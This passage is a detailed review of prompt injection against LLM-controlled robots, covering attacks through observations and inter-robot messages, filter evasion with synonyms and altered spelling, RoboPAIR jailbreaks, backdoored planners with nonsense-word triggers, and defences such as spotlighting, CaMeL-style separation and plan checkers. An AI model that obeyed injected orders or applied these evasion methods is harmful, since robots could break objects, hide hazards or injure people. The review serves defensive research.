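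### Injected text in a simulated kitchen

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested how injected text affects one robot over many steps and how it spreads to others. They ran LLaMAR 252 times in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. Two of them also wrote the theoretical analysis of a ground robot with a cloud model.

LLaMAR divides planning among several calls to a language model. The Planner module lists subtasks, the Actor chooses every robot's next action and writes the memory note, and the Verifier decides which subtasks are complete. In the released code, the main loop doesn't call a fourth module, the Corrector. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, because the model LLaMAR was built for was no longer available.

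All runs took place in the same kitchen and lasted at most 30 steps. In the main task, the robot had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge. The attacker's goal was either to break a mug and an egg, which took two steps, or to leave a knife inside a closed microwave, which took four.

The researchers injected text into either the task field or the observation field. LLaMAR has no OCR, so they wrote the text directly into the list of observed objects, as if the robot had read a printed notice without error. They therefore regard their success rates as an upper bound.

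The table gives the results for five wordings of the injection, with one robot and the two-step goal. Each wording had five runs in each field. "Attacker's goal" is the share of the attacker's steps that the robot completed, so 0.50 can mean it broke one of the two objects in every run. "User's task" is the share of food items that reached the fridge, which was 0.77 without an attack.

| Wording | Attacker's goal: observation field | Attacker's goal: task field | User's task: observation field | User's task: task field |
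|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Order that claims authority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Notice that gives a reason for the order | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| False report that the fridge is unusable | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Order in the format of robot commands | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

(The false report had a goal of its own, which was to make the robot put the food somewhere else.)

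The plain order had little effect in the observation field but considerably more in the task field, so the model gave observations less weight than the user's request. This difference mostly disappeared when the order came with a claim of authority or a reason.

The order that claimed authority stopped all work on the user's task, but the robot completed only half of the attacker's goal. According to Nagaraja and colleagues, the robot dropped the user's task before exploring the kitchen, so it couldn't find the second object. The false report about the fridge also stopped all work on the user's task. The robot put nothing in the fridge in any of the ten runs and hardly ever used the alternative the text proposed.

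Wording also affected how long the injection kept the robot from its own task. The robot always eventually resumed that task after the notice that gave a reason, but did so in only 20% of runs after the order that claimed authority.

In another task, the robot had to put a plate, a mug and a bowl in the fridge. It broke the mug in 19 of 20 attacked runs, each time before trying to put it away. When the notice was in the observation field, the robot went on to put away the plate and the bowl in all five runs, but it could no longer finish the task because the mug was broken.

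### Longer goals and hidden success

The researchers tried three of the wordings with both goals. In the observation field, mean success fell from 0.63 for the two-step goal to 0.15 for the four-step goal. In the task field, it fell only from 0.57 to 0.45.

The success rate of 0.15 is the share of steps the robot completed, nine of 60 over 15 runs, not the share of runs in which the knife ended up in the microwave. Five of the nine steps came from one wording, three from another and one from the third, so at most one run can have included the full four-step sequence.

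Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the drop to LLaMAR's design, but their paper describes that design inconsistently. In their results, they write that text in the observation field reaches only the Actor, so the Planner module keeps listing legitimate subtasks and the robot stays on task. But their diagram shows all three modules reading the observations, and they later report that the Planner module read injected observations and listed the attacker's subtasks. The prompts that Orozco and colleagues published also give the observations to all three modules. The later account therefore seems more likely, and if it is right, the design does not explain the drop. The model may instead be less likely to keep following an injected order over several steps when the task field still contains the user's request.

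In 10 of the 80 single-robot runs on the main task, the robot finished the user's task and also achieved the attacker's goal. With two or three robots, this happened in 13 of 30 attacked runs. A monitor that only checked whether the food was in the fridge would have passed all of these runs.

These counts seem to include partial success. Over 30 runs with the four-step goal, the robot completed 36 of 120 steps, enough for nine full sequences, but the paper lists 19 runs as achieving the goal. "Both completed" probably means the robot finished its own task and at least one of the attacker's steps.

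### From one robot to the next

When LLaMAR controls several robots, it normally makes one Actor call for the whole team. The prompt lists every robot's observations in a fixed order, and the model returns one action per robot. Nagaraja and colleagues added the notice that gave a reason to one robot's observations and left the other robots' observations unchanged.

| Robots, in prompt order | Robot with the injection | Other robots that carried out at least one of the attacker's actions |
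|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob | Alice | Bob, in 100% of runs |
| Alice, Bob | Bob | Alice, in 0% |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Alice | Bob in 60%, Charlie in 60% |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Charlie | Alice in 0%, Bob in 0% |

The injection spread only to robots that came later in the prompt, though the researchers did not test the middle robot of the three. The 100% rate comes from five runs. When they repeated the test for a later experiment, the injection reached Bob in only 60% of runs.

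When Alice's observations contained the notice, the model gave most of the attacker's work to Bob. Bob carried out an average of 2.0 of the attacker's actions per run, while Alice carried out 0.6 and kept putting food away. Someone investigating the broken mug would probably suspect Bob, although the notice had entered through Alice. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore recommend recording which robot's input led to which robot's action.

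They attribute the one-way spread to reading order, saying that the model chooses Alice's action before it reads an injection in Bob's observations. This doesn't fit the published LLaMAR prompt, which gives the model all the robots' observations before it produces any output. An injection in Bob's observations could therefore influence Alice's action too.

Alternatively, the model may tend to assign extra work to later robots, whichever robot's observations contained the notice. When both robots' observations contained it, Bob carried out 7.2 of the attacker's actions per run and Alice only 2.4. The three-robot results also fit this explanation. Swapping the robots' positions, or having the model give Bob's action first, could show which explanation is right, but the paper reports neither test.

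Nagaraja and colleagues advise designers to put robots that handle untrusted input last in the prompt. Their results suggest that this would confine the attack without weakening it. Attack success was 0.80 whether the notice was in Alice's observations or Bob's. The team finished the user's task in three of five runs when the notice was in Alice's observations, but in none of five when it was in Bob's. The advice also works only if some robots receive only trusted input, and any robot with a camera or microphone receives untrusted input.

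### Separate calls, separate memories and an earlier end

A more effective defence is to call the Actor once for each robot and give it only that robot's observations. The researchers put the notice in Alice's observations and compared the two arrangements.

| Result | One shared call | One call per robot |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Bob carried out any of the attacker's actions | 60% | 0% |
| Attacker's actions by Alice, per run | 0.8 | 4.4 |
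| Attacker's goal completed by the team | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| User's task completed by the team | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Using a separate call for each robot protected Bob but not Alice. The model could no longer assign the attacker's work to a teammate, so Alice did all of it. With three robots, separate calls kept both of Alice's teammates from doing any of the attacker's work. When the researchers put the notice in both Alice's and Bob's observations, Bob followed it in every run, whether the robots had separate calls or shared one.

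The protection is incomplete despite the 0% result, because the robots still shared a Planner module. In three of the five runs, that module read Alice's observations and added the attacker's subtasks to the list that both Alice and Bob received. Bob ignored them, apparently because they conflicted with the user's request in the task field.

With this defence, a team of three robots needs five model calls per step instead of three: one for each robot, one for the Planner and one for the Verifier. The robots may also coordinate less well if the model can't compare their views when it chooses their actions.

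The remaining route is the shared memory. In all five runs with a specially worded injection, the injected content entered that memory, and in one run Bob eventually carried out one of the attacker's actions.

Giving each robot its own memory would close this route. Nagaraja and colleagues propose this but did not test it, and they expect it to make teamwork harder because robots could no longer learn what others had found from a shared memory. A designer could instead let robots share only fixed kinds of fact, such as an object's name and position. This would make it much harder for an injection to pass an order from one robot to another, although a false position could still spread.

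In the run where Bob broke the egg, the team had already finished the user's task. Nagaraja and colleagues therefore also suggest ending the episode as soon as the task is complete, so that the planner isn't called again and can't act on the injection. This precaution is easy to add, but it needs a reliable way to detect that the task is complete.

LLaMAR's published loop stops when no subtasks remain open, so an injection can keep it running by adding subtasks. To decide when to stop, the software should instead compare the state of the kitchen with the user's original request. An attacker who forges a "done" report could still end the task too soon, and a patrol robot or a home assistant may never reach a natural end.

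### Spread without a shared prompt

Robots with separate planners can still pass on an injection if they exchange messages. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which each robot had its own language model. The attacker talked directly to one robot instead of using environmental feedback. However, a physical sign that misled the same robot could in principle start a similar chain.

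Of 832 unsafe events, 61.5% followed messages that other robots had forwarded, and 10.3% came after at least five forwards. A model's ability to refuse harmful requests did not predict how well its team resisted. GPT-5.1 got a perfect security score when the researchers tested it alone, but the attack spread widely through a team that used it. The attack software partly drove this spread. In the published procedure, it picks the next robot to receive the message and retries robots that have not yet adopted it.

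A false report can affect several robots even when no text passes between them. In many warehouses, a central program plans routes one robot at a time and reserves each stretch of floor for that robot at a particular time. If the program accepts a false report of an obstacle, the first robot's detour may take space that the second robot needed. The second robot then has to change its route too, although it was never going near the supposed obstacle.

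*Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems* (Bin Khalid and Min, 2026) starts after a language model has accepted an attacker's report of an obstacle. The system treats the obstacle as provisional. It sends some robots to inspect the place from a safe distance, lets others take a temporary detour if their routes cross it, and keeps the rest on their original plans. The language model that assigns these roles receives only the location of the reported obstacle, not the attacker's message. In simulation, this limited the disruption that spread through the fleet.

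In those tests, every reported obstacle was false and every inspecting robot's scan was accurate. An attacker who could also forge range readings could make the inspection confirm a false obstacle. Even without that ability, an attacker could keep sending false reports to keep some of the fleet busy with inspections.

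## Filtering feedback before it reaches the planner

Words from a sign, a loudspeaker or another robot all pass through the robot's software before they reach the planner, so designers can add defences there. Text masking removes all writing from the image, including writing the robot needs. Other defences try to keep the useful text while stopping the planner from obeying orders in it. These range from an extra sentence in the prompt to a redesign in which the model that reads outside text cannot choose actions.

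### A warning in the prompt

In secure prompting, the designer adds a sentence telling the model to distrust part of its input, as Samarakoon and colleagues did for their paper notes. *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Dewitt and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this on a simulated robot. GPT-4o controlled the robot, which had to find a red can in a room with walls, footballs and a second robot that moved at random. At each step, the model received a camera image, a picture made from the laser scan, and a written instruction from the operator.

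As a defence, the prompt warned the model that the operator's instruction might come from an attacker and told it to prioritise its own task if the two conflicted. The model also had to comment on each input and state whether it was an attack.

Two of the attacks arrived as text through the operator's interface. One gave an obviously dangerous order, such as driving into a wall. The other gave an order that sounded reasonable but led the robot away from the can. A third attack replaced the camera image with an irrelevant one.

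The two text attacks are direct prompt injection, because they appear to come from the operator. Only the false camera image was an attack through feedback, and the model never detected it, with or without the defence. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their performance results, so their headline improvement of about 30.8% doesn't cover attacks through feedback.

That figure averages six relative changes:

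| Measure | Change with the defence | Average of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of alarms that were real attacks) | +51.9% | |
| Recall (share of attacks that raised an alarm) | +28.1% | |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | +31.4% | Detection: 37.1% |
| Exploration score | +99.9% | |
| Text processed per model call | 2.9% more | |
| Response time | 23.9% longer | Performance: 24.4% |

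The last two changes count against the defence, so the performance average is (99.9 − 2.9 − 23.9) / 3, or 24.4%. The mean of 37.1% and 24.4% is about 30.8%.

None of the six metrics measures the share of attacks that succeeded. The exploration score comes closest. A run scores 1 if the robot reaches the can. If the robot runs out of time or crashes, it earns partial credit for the steps it took, at a lower rate after a crash. The score can therefore improve even if the robot doesn't find the can more often.

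Relative improvements can also look large when the starting score is low. With the defence, the model still caught only 21% to 40% of the dangerous orders and 13% to 54% of the plausible ones, depending on how many instructions the attacker had replaced. Without it, the model caught none of the plausible orders, so a percentage increase can't be calculated for them. The paper doesn't explain how it handled this, but its averages roughly fit a calculation that uses the new score as the increase, so that a recall of 0.32 counts as a 32% improvement.

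### Adding a memory and a collision check

*SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024) combined the warning with two other mechanisms. The software added the previous command and its result to each new prompt so that the model could detect instructions that contradicted what had just happened. It also checked each forward movement against the laser scan and requested a new command from the model if the robot would end up too close to an obstacle.

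They tested the combination in four simulated rooms. The table shows the exploration score without and with the framework.

| Room | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 0.76 → 1.00 | 0.56 → 0.79 |
| Footballs | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.16 → 0.61 |
| Moving robots | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Both | 0.30 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.44 |

The paper's headline figure of 267% is the increase in score from 0.12 to 0.44 in the last room. But the framework also more than doubled the score in that room without an attack, so some of the improvement under attack probably came from better navigation. In the room with moving robots, an attack still reduced the protected robot's score from 0.78 to 0.32.

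A year later, *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presented the three mechanisms as one framework for security and safety. It reports the same 30.8% as the first study. Averaged over the attack rates, detection recall rose from 0.25 to 0.30 for dangerous orders and from 0 to 0.32 for plausible ones, so the protected model still missed about 70% of each.

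It isn't clear how much the warning itself contributed. The first study described the collision check and the record of past commands as parts of the robot, and only the warning and the response format as the defence. The 2025 paper defines its unprotected robot as one that lacks the warning, the record and the collision check. If the 30.8% comes from that comparison, the collision check may have prevented some crashes that the model's commands would have caused.

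The 2025 paper also reports an improvement of 325% across the four rooms. This figure is again an average of relative changes, and some of the starting values are close to zero. In the room with footballs, for instance, the detection rate in *SafeEmbodAI* rose from 0.02 to 0.35, an increase of 1,650%. The two papers also define this rate differently, although they share several values. *SafeEmbodAI* defines it as the share of all steps that the model flagged, whereas the 2025 paper describes it as the share of attacks that the model identified. According to the 2025 paper, half the instructions were attacks, so a perfect detector would score 0.5 by the first definition and 1 by the second.

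The most useful addition in 2025 was a test on a real robot, which had to find a yellow recycling bin among foam blocks. The defence raised the exploration score from 0.36 to 0.50 under dangerous orders and from 0.25 to 0.32 under plausible ones. Both gains were smaller than in simulation. Zhang and colleagues again delivered the attacks through the operator's interface and assumed that the sensor readings were genuine. Their three papers provide some evidence that a warning helps a robot when its operator's orders are suspicious, but very little about attacks through signs, speech or forged sensor readings.

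### Rules first, then a language model as judge

A filter inspects text before the planner receives it and blocks what looks like an attack. Dorzhiev first measured how often five models followed injected text without a filter. He used the same kinds of orders as in his speech test and ran each 100 times per model. He then built a filter for his simulated robot.

| Model | Plain order to drop earlier instructions | Disguised as a system message | With role markers |
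|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B (about 4B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. Size did not predict resistance, although with only one model per size, the test can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Llama-3-8B and Qwen resisted every plain order and followed every disguised one. Dorzhiev suggests that their training taught them to resist particular words, such as those telling a model to ignore its instructions. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models resist familiar attack patterns without reliably recognising where text came from.

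These high rates may partly reflect the robot's design. Its legitimate orders come from the same text as the injected ones, and even the harmless baseline label is an order to go to zone A. Following labels is therefore part of this planner's task, which would not be true of a planner that received its task elsewhere and read labels only to identify objects.

The filter, which Dorzhiev calls a hybrid semantic firewall, works in two stages:

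1. Rules search the text for listed words, role markers, imitation system messages and suspicious line breaks. They also check whether it names both zones.
2. Text that matches nothing goes straight to the planner. Text that names both zones gets blocked at once. Anything else that matches a rule goes to a second language model, the judge, which labels it safe or malicious. If the judge fails to answer, the filter blocks the text.

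With the filter, the average attack success rate fell from 83.5% to 0%. The filter also blocked all four attacks that Dorzhiev rendered as images and passed through OCR, including one that was blurred. But all three kinds of order in the table name both zones, so by the paper's description, the two-zone rule would have blocked them all without the word list or the judge.

Dorzhiev next wrote 19 disguised orders and tried each 30 times against Llama-3.3-70B, the planner that had followed every undisguised attack. Some used synonyms or altered spelling. Others claimed authority, gave a business reason, or only stated that a package had moved. The robot went to the wrong zone in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%. All 58 were among the 60 trials of two orders, one with unusual vocabulary and one with altered spelling.

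The 10.2% measures the filter and the planner together. Three more wordings got past the filter, but they were so garbled that the planner ignored them and went to the right zone. The filter itself therefore missed five of the 19 wordings, or 26%. A planner better at reading garbled text might have followed those three as well.

### Why the judge never saw the successful attacks

The judge receives only text that the rules have already marked as suspicious. Both successful wordings matched no rule, so they went straight to the planner. The share of attacks that such a filter misses is:

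missed by the rules + (sent to the judge × wrongly cleared by the judge)

The second term can't be negative, so even a perfect judge can't reduce the total below what the rules miss. In this arrangement, a judge can help only by clearing harmless text that matched a rule, which reduces false alarms.

Sending every message to the judge would remove this limit but require an extra model call for each piece of text in the loop. The judge would also be a language model that reads the attacker's words. Dorzhiev used Llama-3-8B, which had followed every disguised order in the table when it was the planner. That result is a reason not to rely on the judge alone, though it doesn't prove that the model would fail in that role. He proposes, but did not build, a third stage that compares the meaning of each message with known attacks, which might catch synonyms.

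The two-zone rule accounts for most of the filter's effect, but it would be hard to use outside this test. Orders to carry a box from zone A to zone B, orders to use zone B if zone A is full, and corrections by the owner all name two zones, so the filter would block them without sending them to the judge. Dorzhiev's test for false alarms couldn't reveal this because each of its 20 harmless commands named only one zone. The filter passed all 20, but a filter that wrongly blocks one command in ten would also pass all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

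Developers of filters for software agents have a harder test for false alarms. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. A robot version could include delivery orders with two destinations, safety notices written as commands, and packets with instructions to discard the contents after a certain date.

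The rule also lets an attacker easily interrupt work. If the robot refuses any label that names two zones, someone can prevent a delivery by adding the name of a second zone. An attacker can also replace the whole label with an ordinary order to go to zone B, which has exactly the same form as the harmless commands. A filter that looks only at wording can't block that label without blocking legitimate ones, because telling them apart requires information about who wrote them.

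### Marking and ranking the sources

Some defences show the model where text came from. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, changes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *RAISED* (2026) describes a simple version for software agents. Software puts special marks before and after every piece of outside text, and the system prompt explains the marks and instructs the model not to follow instructions between them. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's task after each piece of outside text. Neither method requires training, but in a closed loop the repeated task makes the prompt longer at every step.

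An attacker can imitate the marks around untrusted text so that the passage seems to have ended. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* describes a countermeasure, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, that keeps changing the marks and the layout of the prompt. This should work especially well against printed signs, because the attacker has to choose the wording before the robot arrives. It would work only if the planner receives the sign as text from OCR, since software can't put marks around writing in an image without first finding it.

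Even genuine marks don't isolate the text between them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that spotlighting helps identify sources but doesn't completely separate trusted from untrusted text, since both still share one context. Ye and colleagues' finding that a passage's style can outweigh its role mark is consistent with this.

Training can make models respond more consistently to such marks. In an instruction hierarchy, developers train a model to rank its sources, so that the designer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank outside data. *SecPO* (2026) describes how training of this kind works:

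1. Developers take a trusted request and some harmless data, and record the ordinary model's answer.
2. They insert an injected instruction into the data.
3. They train the model to give the recorded answer anyway.

For a robot, the request might be to put the fruit in the blue basket, and the data might be a description of the table. After training, the model should choose the blue basket even if the description includes a note with a different order. The model doesn't have to recognise the note as harmful, so this training also covers orders that are harmless in themselves.

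According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, instruction hierarchies reduce the risk of injection but don't eliminate it, and researchers have tested them mainly on standalone models rather than deployed agents. No published study seems to have trained a robot's planner to rank its sensors in this way.

The training also requires someone to decide in advance which parts of the prompt to trust, and *SecPO* assumes the agent is told this. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) goes further and treats any instruction from an untrusted source as malicious. That is reasonable for an assistant that summarises web pages, but robots have legitimate uses for such instructions. For example, CoPAL's error messages suggest the next action, and a visitor may need to tell the robot to stop.

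*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* proposes giving sources different privileges instead. Each piece of information would carry a record of who supplied it, how fresh it is and which actions it may influence. For example, a visitor's voice could stop the robot but not send it somewhere new, and a label could help identify an object without changing the task. The planner may ignore these privileges if it only reads them as text, just as it may ignore a warning, so they need to be enforced by software to be reliable.

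### A planner that never reads outside text

Some designs for software agents enforce such limits with two models, an arrangement developers call the dual-LLM pattern. One model plans and chooses actions but never receives outside text. The other, called the quarantined model, reads outside text but has no access to tools and can only return values, such as a name or a date.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

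1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. Where the program needs information from outside text, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records its source and who may read it.
5. Before each action, a rule written in code checks the action, its details and their tags, and allows or denies it.

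If the user requests a piece of fruit, the program might look at the counter, use the quarantined model to identify which object is a fruit, pick that object up and take it to the user. A note on the counter with instructions to break a mug might mislead the quarantined model, but that model could only return the name of an object, and the program has no step for breaking anything.

The tags matter because an attacker may still be able to influence the details of a permitted step. A software agent's program might correctly send a file but take the recipient's address from a doctored document. A rule can block sending the file to an address from that source. A robot could have a similar rule against delivering medicine to a room whose number came only from a sign.

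*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on software agents in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks and injections, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Unlike a filter, CaMeL doesn't need to recognise an attack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) cautions that systems of this kind often relax their own rules to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) studies another difficulty, injections that cross from one agent to another. If a robot accepted a teammate's message as a trusted request, its planning model could still receive the attacker's words.

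There seems to be no published test on a robot of a design that separates reading from planning. None of the six representative defences listed in the survey by Huang and colleagues does this. The closest test is the kitchen one with a separate model call for each robot, which separated the robots from each other but did not separate reading from planning. Nagaraja and colleagues call the attack success that remained "irreducible under this defense".

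A robot also needs a trusted way to receive the user's request. A shared microphone doesn't provide one unless the software can tell voices apart. Dorzhiev's robot would have no trusted request, since its orders come from labels.

### What happens when the plan depends on what the robot sees

A program written in advance has to cover whatever the robot may find, so it needs branches, such as taking the apple if there is no orange or trying again if a grasp fails. The observation then determines which branch runs, even though the planning model never reads the observation.

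Agents that operate a computer through its screen have the same problem, because they can't predict what a page will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to them. The planning model writes all the branches before the agent looks at the screen, so an injected instruction can't add a step. A separate perception model then answers questions about what is on the screen. But an attacker can still use what the paper calls branch steering, showing a fake button that makes the perception model answer falsely and sends the program down the branch the attacker wants.

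*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and Shumailov, 2026) tested these attacks on 101 tasks. They succeeded 94.4% of the time against ordinary computer-use agents and 89.5% of the time against agents with the basic dual-LLM design. The dual-LLM design therefore gave little protection against false information, although it stops nearly all injected instructions in another benchmark.

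Robots probably have the same weakness, as Dorzhiev's false laser scans illustrate. Each description sent to the planner marked eight sectors as either clear or close, so only 256 (2⁸) different descriptions were possible. None of them contains an instruction, so even a filter that blocked every instruction would not have stopped the attack.

A designer also cannot solve this by preventing observations from influencing the plan, because that would reopen the loop and lose the benefits of feedback. The robot needs to react when the apple is missing, so anyone who can make it register the apple as missing can change what it does.

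Separation can limit the robot's possible reactions. If a program has three yes-or-no checks, it has at most eight routes. An attacker who controls all three answers can choose the worst of these, but can't make the robot do anything outside them. For a robot that fetches fruit, the worst route may be bringing the wrong item. A robot that clears a kitchen and throws away anything labelled as spoiled may throw away good food or someone's medicine.

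Zingrillo and colleagues propose COBRA, a design that fixes limits for each branch before the agent starts, including which destinations and details the branch may use. On a robot, this could mean that the discard branch applies only to food and only to one bin. The limits still have to allow the legitimate action, so they would not stop a false label on a packet of food.

When a robot following a fixed program meets a situation that no branch covers, it can stop and ask a person, or it can call the planning model again with a description of what went wrong. Calling the model again restores the flexibility of the closed loop but gives outside information a way back into the planner. A designer could reduce this danger by passing on only values from a fixed list, such as "grasp failed" and the name of a known object, instead of free text. The planner would lose details that might help it recover,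 such as the suggested fixes in CoPAL, and a forged "grasp failed" would still look the same as a real one.

Facts therefore need a different kind of protection than instructions do, such as authenticated messages or a second sensor. Where neither is available, a designer can at least limit how much a single observation may change the plan. For instance, one camera reading might be enough to choose between two apples, but not to choose a branch of the plan that heats, pours or discards something.

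## Checking the plan before the robot moves

An injected instruction or a forged reading causes physical harm only if the planner turns it into an action and the robot carries that action out. A plan checker, which sits between the planner and the motors, can therefore prevent harm without detecting the injection. If the planner orders the robot to break a mug, the checker receives the same proposed action whether the order came from a note on the counter, a voice or a forged error message. (The controller must have no way around the checker. If the checker crashes, the robot has to stop instead of carrying out the plan unchecked.)

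A plan checker needs the proposed actions, the rules and the state of the world. Without the state, it can't determine whether switching on a stove will heat a pan or set fire to paper. The designer can write the rules before the robot starts work, but the description of the stove must come from the robot's sensors, which an attacker may also have influenced.

### Rules as formulas

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A rule that the robot must never approach a certain person looks like this:

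G(!goto(person_1))

The G means "at every step", the exclamation mark means "not", and goto(person_1) is the action of going to that person. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states, and steps through it one action at a time. This formula needs only two states. The automaton starts in "safe" and moves to "violated" if the plan contains goto(person_1) anywhere, regardless of any justification in the planner's output.

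*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor that checks a GPT-4 planner's proposed actions against safety rules. A person writes each rule in English, a language model translates it into a formula, and an expert checks the translation. If an action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it, and the planner receives an explanation and tries again.

In a household simulator, the planner had to follow everyday rules, such as closing the fridge after opening it. It followed them in 30% of runs when its prompt didn't include them and in 56% when it did. With the monitor, it followed them in 94% of runs, and in 100% after experts checked the formulas. The expert-checked version also completed 98% of its tasks. However, someone has to write and check the rules for each new setting. The experiments had no attacker, and the monitor took the positions and states of objects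 directly from the simulator.

### How RoboGuard writes its own formulas

RoboGuard, the system that Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, describe, adapts general rules to each scene automatically:

1. Before deployment, the designer supplies general rules in ordinary language and a list of the robot's possible actions. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically, and to stay away from hazardous areas.
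2. While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a world model, a graph of the places and objects it has found and how they connect.
3. A second language model receives the rules, the possible actions and the world model. It doesn't receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request can't reach it. For each rule, it writes a short reason and a formula that applies the rule to the present scene.
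4. Software joins the formulas into one and converts it into an automaton.
5. The software translates the proposed plan into the same notation and runs it through the automaton.
6. If the plan satisfies the formula, the robot may carry it out. If not, RoboGuard returns the safety formula in its place.

The researchers describe the last step as keeping as much of the user's plan as safety allows, but their published algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety formula alone.

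One of their examples has a person, a drill and a doorway. The second model forbids going to the person and inspecting the drill, and writes this formula for the doorway:

G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))

The arrow means "if this happens, then", and F means "at some point from now on". The model's stated reason is that the robot must leave the doorway immediately to avoid blocking it. The formula is weaker, because any later action other than going to the doorway satisfies it, even one the robot performs while still standing there. RoboGuard enforces the formula and not the reason, so a mistake in the translation affects what the robot may do.

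### RoboGuard's results and cost

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation with GPT-4o as both the planner and the rule writer. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto someone, and ran all 70 in three environments. Some attacks used RoboPAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until the planner complies.

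| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.25% | 0.1% |
| Request inside a jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, developed on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker sees the guard's inputs and outputs | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker sees the guard's formulas | – | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker sees the formulas and the world model | – | 5.2% |

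The 0.1% can't be a simple count, since one success in 210 trials would be about 0.5%. The guarded robot still completed all its safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR produced an unsafe plan in all 35 trials without the guard and in none with it. When the second model produced formulas without written reasons, unsafe plans in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

Each check takes one model call and about 3,500 to 4,300 tokens. The researchers point out that an attacker needs 15 calls and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens to develop an attack. But the attacker only has to do this once, while a robot that checks 20 plans during a task could use about 87,000 tokens.

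In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) retested RoboGuard and found more failures. It let through 5.7% of 70 harmful requests, and 10% when the attacker could see its internal decisions. They also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a harmful one. RoboGuard let 9.3% of these attacks through and handled only 16.5% of the instructions correctly. Handling a mixed instruction correctly meant doing all the harmless tasks and leaving out the harmful one, which a checker can't do by accepting or rejecting the whole plan.

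Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard did so because a formula was wrong. In one case, the instruction was to leave an oven on with its door open, and the formula forbade the robot to turn the oven off. In another, the attacker wanted the robot to move a carbon monoxide detector to a closet shelf, and RoboGuard's formulas required the detector to end up there. A model that never received the request seems unlikely to have written that rule, so the retest may not have fully kept the request from the model that wrote the formulas.

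Taheri and colleagues propose their own system, RuleGraph, which splits the instruction into subtasks and discards the harmful ones. Language models then write and judge a separate plan for each safety rule, and merge the plans in pairs until one plan satisfies every rule. No attack succeeded against it, and it handled 83.5% of the longer instructions correctly, although its designers also wrote those instructions. RuleGraph needs many more model calls. If eight rules apply and no two plans are identical, it has 15 planning stages (8 + 4 + 2 + 1), each with at least one call to write a plan and one to judge it.

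### PROTEA and planners with hidden triggers

A formula covers only the harms that a person or a model wrote into it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge directly whether a plan is harmful.

The researchers designed PROTEA partly in response to planners with hidden triggers, which several of them had studied before. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) considered robots that share one large model on a server, with a small set of values tuned for each robot's tasks. An attacker who supplies the training data for those values can make the planner produce a harmful plan whenever a certain nonsense word appears in the task. Across seven models, the triggers worked in 97% to 100% of tests, and the planners behaved normally in more than 99% of tests without them. In a demonstration with a real robot arm, toy fruit and a toy knife,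 a request to serve an apple produced a plan that ended with cutting a toy hand.

This attack is a backdoor rather than an injection through feedback. Even so, a designer can't rely on such a planner to refuse harmful orders, so something outside the planner has to check the plan.

PROTEA first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the world. Then, for each action in turn, a judge model receives the action, the current description and the earlier actions, and decides whether the action is malicious. If it isn't, a second model call predicts how the action will change the world, and PROTEA stores the new description in an external memory. For example, a plan might have the robot pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated things, and then serve coffee in the cup. No single action looks alarming, but the memory should still record that the cup contains bleach.

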